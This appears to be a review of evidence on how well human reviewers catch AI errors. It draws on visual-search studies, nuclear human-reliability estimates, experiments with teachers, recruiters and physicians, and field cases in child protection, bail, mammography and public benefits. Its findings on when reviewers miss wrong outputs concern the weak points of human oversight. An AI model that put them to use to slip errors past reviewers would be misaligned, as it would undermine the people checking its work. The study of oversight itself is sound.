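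People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 visual search task by Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches that contained a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more when targets appear in 10% of searches or fewer. The invented agency's error rate, 10%, is within that range. Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

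If reviewers of AI behave in the same way, h falls as the model improves, while the break-even ratio rises. How much this matters depends on the cause. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a change in threshold, where people who seldom find a target want more evidence before they report one. In that case f falls as well, and when mistakes are equally harmful, a stricter threshold is optimal under signal detection theory. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to lapses of attention. They compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people. If lapses are the cause, h falls without a compensating fall in f.

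The effect is also hard to eliminate. *Individual differences* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, increased detection of rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

Most of this research uses pictures, in which the target is visible to anyone who looks in the right place. A caseworker can read a wrongly refused claim with full attention and still miss the error, because the fact that would reveal it isn't in the file. But a caseworker can look things up, unlike a participant in a search experiment. The effect probably extends to reviewers of AI outputs, but the 30% and 40% figures are poor guides to its size.

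### What safety engineers assume

An organisation that hasn't measured how many errors its reviewers correct has to assume a rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food-aid payments, assumes that the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that people correct 80% of the real errors it flags, which would fix 64% of detectable errors. When people reviewed only the AI's flags, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target with a 60% human correction rate, and 21 reached it with perfect correction.

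Nuclear engineers have been making such assumptions for much longer. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, drafted what became the 1983 handbook for THERP, a method of predicting human error rates. Their draft estimates the probability that someone checking another person's work will miss an error:

- 0.01 for a hands-on check that involves taking a measurement
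- 0.05 for a special one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice
- 0.10 for routine checking with a checklist or written procedure
- 0.20 for routine checking without one

The uncertainty is wide, from 0.10 to 0.9 for routine checks without written materials. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. The inspectors found fewer when inspection was passive and when defect rates were 1% or less.

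For most AI outputs, the checklist figure of 90% is better treated as an optimistic guess at h. This is mainly because Swain and Guttmann assume that the checker can observe the facts directly, without interpretation, as when checking whether a valve is open. Entitlement to a benefit can depend on how a caseworker interprets three years of irregular invoices. The handbook's list also has no false override rate. If the benefits agency set h at 90%, it might expect its 1,000 errors to fall to 100, but with an f of 5%, 550 would remain.

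The estimates also assume that somebody really does the check. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt and watch the meter while a worker tightened the bolt. Instead, the inspector asked the worker what the torque should be. The worker tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. The check should have caught 90% of wrong settings, but it added no protection when done this way.

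Safety analysts also give people limited credit for responding to alarms, which is a different task from routine checking. In the chemical industry, they commonly assume that an operator with a clear alarm and enough time will still fail about one time in ten. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US nuclear regulator, teach a similar rule for operators' actions after something has gone wrong. A first, deliberately cautious analysis should never put the failure probability for a single action below 0.1, though a more detailed analysis can justify a lower figure.

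These figures are for problems that an alarm has already detected, so they apply better to a reviewer who responds to warnings than to one who reads every decision. A wrong refusal usually comes without a warning. The course's advice about time applies to both kinds of reviewer. In one method the course covers, barely adequate time makes a failure of diagnosis ten times as likely, and inadequate time makes it certain. A caseworker who checks 500 claims in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each.

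## Do reviewers catch wrong AI outputs in experiments?

Reviewers in experiments catch some wrong AI outputs but miss many, even when they are professionals in their own field. In the medical studies where these rates can be calculated, reviewers corrected between about 20% and 45% of the wrong outputs and turned between 10% and 20% of the right ones into mistakes. Most of these groups ended up with more errors than the AI had made alone. People often still do better with an AI than without one, but that is little evidence that they oversee it well.

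### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people treat an error differently when they think an AI made it. They asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade one piece of student work each. The work contained five answers and came with a list of which were right and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers were told that a colleague had proposed the mark, and others that an AI system had. The fair mark was 8 in the "harsh" version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the "lenient" version, where only one was.

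A teacher who kept the proposed mark of 5 would be 3 points off in either version. In the harsh version, teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the mark were 1.38 points off on average, and those who thought an AI had were 1.58 points off. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the averages were 1.93 for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

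Undermarked students lost some marks because of the AI label, but they lost more because teachers generally failed to correct the proposed mark. In the harsh version, teachers removed only about half of the error under either label, although they had the answer key and only had to count to four. In the lenient version, they removed less than 40%. Some may have had reasons to depart from the key, such as wanting to encourage a weak student. Goulas and colleagues also had no group that graded the work without seeing the proposed 5, so it's unclear how far off the teachers would have been without it.

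Every proposed mark in the experiment was wrong, so the experiment can't show how often teachers change a correct mark to a wrong one. The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between some of these groups and their colleagues were uncertain, but the results give an organisation little reason to assume that the staff most confident with technology will be the best reviewers.

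### Recruiters and lenders given biased recommendations

A teacher can check a mark against the answers, but discrimination is harder to spot because each recommendation may look reasonable by itself and the fault appears only in the pattern across many recommendations.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues examined this problem in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers within a time limit and played a game in which they could repay or keep money that someone had lent them. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' earnings depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

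About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and against Italians.

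The professionals often overrode the model, though. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithmic advice, rather than automation bias. Their overrides partly reflected their own preferences about gender and nationality, and the model's bias still came through in their decisions, so an organisation that counted overrides as evidence of good oversight would have been badly misled.

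Online participants in the United States followed a biased system much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people a job description and five CVs at a time, with four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants made their first choice without AI, then saw simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The researchers took the moderate level of bias from tests of real language models.

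Across 1,526 usable trials, people who saw no recommendations or balanced ones chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the AI recommended only one group for high-status jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was. When the bias was moderate, their choices closely matched the AI's, with no significant difference. A low opinion of the AI gave limited protection, as participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs after seeing one-sided recommendations against them.

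The participants in Wilson and colleagues' study had little reason to object to any single recommendation, because the candidates the AI favoured were as good as the ones it passed over. The AI was only breaking ties, which may be why they followed it much more closely than the European professionals did, who were choosing between people with visible differences, stood to earn money from a good choice and had just written down what they were looking for. But a recruiter with a pile of similar CVs is in much the same position as Wilson's participants, and candidates who don't get an interview lose out even when the recruiter had little reason to object.

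### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments can count errors more directly, because researchers can compare each diagnosis with an accepted answer.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group that received unaltered recommendations. Physicians who received the planted errors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. About 70% of the participants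 in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The averages probably understate the harm from wrong recommendations, since half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the planted errors lowered the share of correct first diagnoses by about 29 percentage points on the other three. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been without AI.

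The best-known figures come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and the researchers deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

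These results give both rates needed to calculate the errors left after review. The very experienced group had a correction rate of 45.5%. Its false override rate, the share of right suggestions after which it gave a wrong category, was 17.7%.

A more recent study used an AI's real errors instead of planted ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant called CORA, which looks up medical texts and cites them in its answers. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Only one physician did worse overall.

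CORA therefore helped the physicians a great deal, but even with its help they were less accurate than CORA alone. The counts in the paper imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians ended up right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, a correction rate of 34%, and wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right, mostly because they stuck to a wrong answer of their own.

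The table below applies the formula for errors after review to both medical studies. For the radiologists, it uses the 40 mammograms that included wrong suggestions.

| Reviewers | AI's error rate | Correction rate | False override rate | Errors per 1,000, AI alone | Errors per 1,000, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 30% | 20% | 20% | 300 | 383 |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 30% | 25% | 19% | 300 | 357 |
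| Radiologists, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 18% | 300 | 287 |
| Dermatology physicians | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 125 | 174 |

Only the very experienced radiologists improved on the AI, and only slightly, even though it was wrong often enough to be easy to improve on. If the AI had been wrong 5% of the time, and they had still corrected its wrong answers and spoiled its right ones at the same rates, they would have turned 50 errors per 1,000 into 195. Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements, because two competent radiologists can put the same image in neighbouring categories. Both groups were also making their own decisions with the AI as an adviser, rather than approving its decisions. Reviewers told to override only clear mistakes might spoil fewer right answers, though they would probably also correct fewer wrong ones.

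### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

False overrides are a sign of too little reliance on AI, which the largest radiology experiment found among its participants. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The predictions came from a real model and included its actual mistakes. Measured against the judgments of a panel of five specialists, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it.

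Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but it didn't make them more accurate on average, because gains in some cases roughly cancelled out losses in others. Accuracy improved when the AI gave a disease a very low probability, and fell when it gave an intermediate one. Accuracy also improved for radiologists who had been unsure without the AI, and fell for those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

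To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists with someone who combines the evidence perfectly, using this model:

log odds of disease = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The odds are the chance that the disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Someone who weighs both sources properly has b and d equal to 1. This paper defines automation bias as b being larger than d, which means the person gives the AI too much weight relative to their own judgement. If b is smaller than d, the person shows "automation neglect", as the radiologists did. They also wrongly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

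An invented example shows how the two mistakes interact. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 30%. On its own, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds of disease by 3, but most of that evidence comes from the same shadow. For someone who has already seen the shadow, the prediction should multiply the odds by only 1.2, which raises the chance to 34%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence multiplies by 3 and arrives at 56%. One who makes that mistake but also gives the AI half its proper weight (a b of 0.5) multiplies by the square root of 3, about 1.7, and arrives at 43%, still moving too far towards the AI despite giving it too little weight.

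Under the model, neglect alone could never make the AI harmful, because people would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm comes from double counting, which could also happen in a benefits office where the caseworker and the AI use the same file with little information in it. If both find a claim suspicious because of one odd payslip, the caseworker may count that payslip twice and become too confident.

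### Why people rely on AI both too much and too little

Researchers usually attribute over-reliance to anchoring, reduced effort or deference. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer already seen. It could account for much of what the Greek teachers did, since they all saw the same 5. It can't account for the extra 0.3 points in the harsh version, where the anchor was the same and only its supposed source differed. That difference looks like deference, the tendency to accept an output because of who or what produced it.

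Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers to rate the grader, and calculate that its perceived ability explains about 73% of the effect of the AI label. They suggest that people take harshness as a sign of competence. This explanation is shaky. The teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they let its harsh marks stand because they thought it more competent. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so the ratings may partly be justifications of that choice. The evidence for the label effect itself is stronger, because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

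Some apparent bias may be a sensible response to misleading information from the researchers. Collins's *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* discusses an experiment in which researchers told participants that a model was 85% accurate and gave them practice examples chosen to match that figure. In the test itself, the model was 66.5% accurate. Participants had good reason to follow it if they believed the researchers. The mammogram readers had similar reason to trust their system after ten correct suggestions in a row. These experiments still show what happens when a system with a good record starts to fail, as one might after a change in its data, but people can miss such a failure without being careless.

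There is less support for reduced effort, the idea that people stop checking once they have an answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, which fits this idea. But the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues spent about 4% longer on each case when they had the AI's predictions. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on using language models for second opinions in medicine, describes a trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 to plan patients' care also took longer. Neither result rules out that the doctors spent the extra time reading the AI's output instead of thinking about the patient.

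Over-reliance and under-reliance can coexist because people often can't tell which outputs are wrong. A reviewer who accepted outputs by tossing a coin would let through about half of the errors and reject about half of the right answers. Real reviewers do better by using cues, such as how sure they feel or whether the output comes with evidence, but these cues mislead them in some cases.

The physicians who used CORA relied heavily on whether its sources seemed to support its answer. When they were initially wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. This was reasonable, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians saw support and on 66% of the others. But when they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of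 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA's, and in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. There were few such cases, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, so some of the cases may have been harder than others. Even so, a cue that is usually right is likely to do the most harm when it's wrong, because people have learned to trust it.

*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) studied 292 online participants who made predictions with help from an algorithm or another person. Those who could adjust the recommendations were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. People need a fair idea of the right answer to recognise a large error, and they may have little to go on in the same cases where an algorithm fails. The participants weren't specialists, so a caseworker might still notice a monthly payment of £40,000. But it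 would be unwise to assume that the same caseworker will notice every large error, even though catching such errors is often the main reason for having a reviewer.

### When review improves on the AI

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a modest margin of about 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was the stronger of the two, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was stronger. They also did worse in decision tasks than in tasks that involved creating something, which is discouraging for human review of decisions.

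Later medical evidence fits this pattern. *AI Consilium* cites a review by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians using a language model outperformed clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, though results varied and the risk of publication bias was substantial. It also describes three randomised trials of physicians with and without language models. Physicians did better with the AI in two of them, but none showed that a physician and an AI together reliably beat the AI alone. As models improve, fewer reviewers will outperform the AI they review.

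A reviewer can still add something to a stronger AI by knowing things it doesn't. In the chest X-ray experiment, access to the clinical history, which the AI never saw, brought the radiologists' assessments 4% closer to the panel's. The researchers also combined each radiologist's estimate with the AI's statistically. The AI alone scored 0.85 and the statistical combination 0.88 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. So the radiologists had useful information, but lost the benefit of it when they combined the estimates in their heads. By the same reasoning, a caseworker who can phone a claimant has a better chance of improving on a model than one who rereads the file the model has already processed.

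Expertise helps too, as the very experienced mammogram readers showed, although they still missed more than half of the wrong suggestions.

In other cases, AI assistance works well mainly because the AI is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Accuracy fell with assistance in 32 readings, 12 of which met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong output, but improvements were more common than losses. The trial provides little evidence of how well pathologists catch wrong outputs, because even someone who accepted every output would have made few mistakes.

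### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

The most obvious problem is that the planted error rates were unrealistically high. All the proposed marks in the Greek experiment were wrong, as were half of the recommendations in one arm of the Pakistani trial and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions. Few organisations would keep using a system that was wrong so often. If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as they do in visual search, reviewers in real offices will catch a smaller share than these participants did. But some experimenters deliberately built trust in the system before it failed, which would make their participants look worse than ordinary reviewers. The dermatology and chest X-ray studies used real models that made their own mistakes, and their results are not much more encouraging.

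Participants also had little at stake. The Greek teachers earned a charity €0.50 by finishing the survey, and no student received the marks. People might try harder if a mistake could hurt someone. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether incentives mattered by offering some of their radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy. It made no significant difference, though a bonus is a weaker motive than the fear of missing someone's cancer. Their participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients in hospital, so low stakes probably had little effect on them. There are no similar checks for the teachers or the online recruiters.

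The tasks were artificial in ways that could make reviewers seem better or worse at catching errors than they are in practice. The teachers had a list of which answers were right, and errors should be harder to catch in real marking, where there is no such list. But a real doctor can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and most of these experiments didn't allow this.

Most of these experiments were also short and gave participants little or no feedback. Some of the recruiters and bankers whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed afterwards complained that they couldn't judge the final decisions because they never learned how well they or the AI had done. Over several months, reviewers who get feedback might learn where a system tends to fail, but reviewers might just as easily stop checking after seeing hundreds of correct outputs in a row.

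## Do people catch errors in systems already in use?

Reviewers catch some errors in systems already in use, mainly when they have information about a case that the system lacks. Their success varies widely, even among colleagues who do the same job with the same tool. In one American city, about one bail judge in ten improved on a risk score by overriding it, while the rest made the results worse.

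### Wrong risk scores at a child-protection hotline

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a computer fault in a tool used by the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county began giving hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible abuse or neglect. The score summarises hundreds of items in the county's records, such as the family's earlier contact with child welfare and the courts. The worker who takes the call decides whether to send an investigator. If the model puts a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the tool flags the case for investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

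After the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw incorrect scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct data. They could then compare calls where workers had seen similar scores but only some of the scores were correct. Researchers could not have run this experiment deliberately, because they would have had to give false scores to people deciding whether a child was safe.

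The hotline staff did not rely on the score alone. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases where the score should have been higher, and in about 30% of the others. The extra visits seem to have been worthwhile. After visiting, social workers offered services to more than half of the families in this range whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

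The staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the fault had flagged wrongly, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, so they were only somewhat better than chance at telling wrong flags from right ones. Rejecting a correct flag can be reasonable, though, for example when a colleague has visited the family recently.

De-Arteaga and colleagues count a score as right if the model would have produced it from correct data, so their results can't show whether workers catch mistakes in the model itself, such as giving too much weight to an old conviction. The fault was also unusually easy to work around, because workers could open the same records and see the true values.

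The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. A family whose score was too low had a more worrying history than the score suggested, and perhaps a more worrying phone call, so even workers who ignored the scores would have investigated such families more often. Before the tool existed, staff investigated 58% of the cases that it would have flagged. They had learned to do the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. They also suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, although a neat summary might have discouraged them from opening the original records.

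A later randomised trial gives stronger evidence that people and a risk score can work well together. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied child-protection teams in Colorado that decided which reports to investigate. The teams could consult a similar score for a random selection of families. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families, even though the teams investigated the same share of reports overall.

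The law didn't allow Grimon and Mills to test the algorithm on its own, so they estimated how it would have performed. They conclude that the teams with the score probably did better than the score alone would have. One likely reason is that the algorithm predicted only how much danger a child was in, while the teams could also consider whether another investigation would help. The researchers' estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, which they measured directly.

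### Judges who override risk scores

Judges in many American courts see a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They often go against it, but not always because they think it's wrong.

Virginia introduced a risk score in the early 2000s to help judges keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cutoff for a recommended alternative to prison with those just above it. The two groups had nearly the same risk, but those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, so the score clearly influenced judges. Even so, judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for one. Stevenson and Doleac found no fall in the overall use of prison and no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

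Much of the disagreement concerned young people. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but the actual increase was 4 points. These overrides may have reduced public safety, but counting them as failures to recognise a correct prediction would be misleading. Judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores, which is much harder to defend.

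Bail is a better test of accuracy, because the law in some places gives judges a single aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where judges had to release most defendants while keeping misconduct before trial low. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again. But nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, so when the algorithm would have freed someone the judge detained, nobody can tell from the records which was right.

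Angelova and colleagues got around this problem by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random. Here is how the method works, with invented figures:

1. *Choose a risk score and look at everyone at or below it.* Because of the rota, each judge saw a similar mix of these defendants.
2. *Compare strict and lenient judges.* Suppose one judge released 80% of this group, and 14% of those released committed misconduct. Another released 90%, and 16% committed misconduct.
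3. *Extend the line to full release.* Misconduct rises by 2 points for every 10 points of release, so it would reach 18% if a judge released the whole group. This is the estimate for an algorithm that frees everyone up to that score.
4. *Match the release rates.* Find the score at which the algorithm would release the same share of all defendants as a particular judge. If 20% of the people that judge released committed misconduct, compared with 18% for the algorithm, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

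The last step prevents an unfair comparison, since a lenient judge will usually see more misconduct simply by releasing more people.

The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

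The successful judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to reliably identify its best six and let only them override the algorithm.

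*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random half of 1,891 bail cases. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge more accurate. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from too many people who would have behaved well if released without it.

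The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant. In the study by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the Wisconsin algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25% when deciding without the algorithm. Some of the judge's advantage may therefore have come from a more sensible threshold rather than from knowing more about each defendant. The trial also covered only one judge, who could have been among the better ones.

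In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research and conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, with no sign that judges rely on them too much. That seems right on average, but some judges may follow a recommendation because it protects them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommending leniency raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who wouldn't have, and a low score gives them a defense if a release goes badly.

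### Radiologists and AI in breast cancer screening

People and AI have worked together best in breast cancer screening, where the radiologist's job was usually quite different from approving an AI's decisions.

In ordinary screening in Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, compared this with AI-supported reading in the PRAIM study of more than 460,000 women. Radiologists who used the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the groups.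 Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI.

One of the AI's two functions was to check the radiologist's reading. The radiologist first read the mammogram without seeing any alert. If they judged it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed them the suspicious area and prompted them to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

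The other function tagged mammograms that looked clearly normal, and radiologists checked the AI by reading these too. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group, but had to recall 1,905 women. They made about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with about 7 in the AI group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, screening with AI would still have found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary screening, with 15% fewer recalls. Although the human check mattered to the 20 women whose cancers it found, it accounted for little of the overall improvement.

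The tag may also have made radiologists less alert. Among mammograms that the AI classified as normal, they found cancer in about 13 of every 100,000 when at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software, compared with about 23 when neither used it and so neither saw the tag. This comparison involves only 45 cancers, and the two groups of women may have differed, so it is only a reason for further study.

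Sweden's MASAI trial is stronger evidence for AI-supported screening because it assigned women to the two methods at random. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI replaced only the second reader, mostly for women at low risk. Earlier results showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

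Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily better, since some of the extra ones might never have caused harm, so the trial also counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Among more than 105,000 women, HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is enough to show that AI-supported screening was no worse. False alarms were equally common in both groups, according to epocrates.

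Both studies measured the whole screening process, and neither was designed to measure how often radiologists correct the AI's mistakes. A hospital could reasonably cite them to support using AI in screening, but they are not evidence that its radiologists will notice when the AI fails.

### Reviewers who were in no position to object

Averages can hide why reviewers let errors through. Three public failures show how important it is that reviewers have the time, information and authority to object.

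Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with tax records and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Many of the mismatches were not real debts, because the scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, as if someone who had worked for six months had earned the same amount every fortnight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), says that staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. They knew enough to object and in theory had the power to, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices they issued, and many processed notices without a proper review. More training would have made little difference while managers cared more about volume than accuracy.

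In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay large sums. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that scored applications for risk and treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand and could act on what they found, but the system did not show them why a score was high. Knowing only that a family was under suspicion, an official could easily read an innocent mistake on a form as a sign of fraud.

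In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades after the pandemic stopped students from sitting exams. EDPS reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that disadvantaged students were affected most. The teachers knew the students but couldn't overrule the algorithm before the results came out. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the method, Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements.

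### What an override rate can show

Organisations can easily count overrides, but the override rate is an unreliable measure of oversight. A reviewer who almost never overrides a system may be approving everything without looking, or may be checking carefully and finding little to change.

With the symbols used earlier, where e is the model's error rate, h the correction rate and f the false override rate, the override rate is:

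eh + (1 − e)f

Very different values of e, h and f can give the same total. The table shows three ways the benefits agency's reviewers could override 2% of 10,000 decisions.

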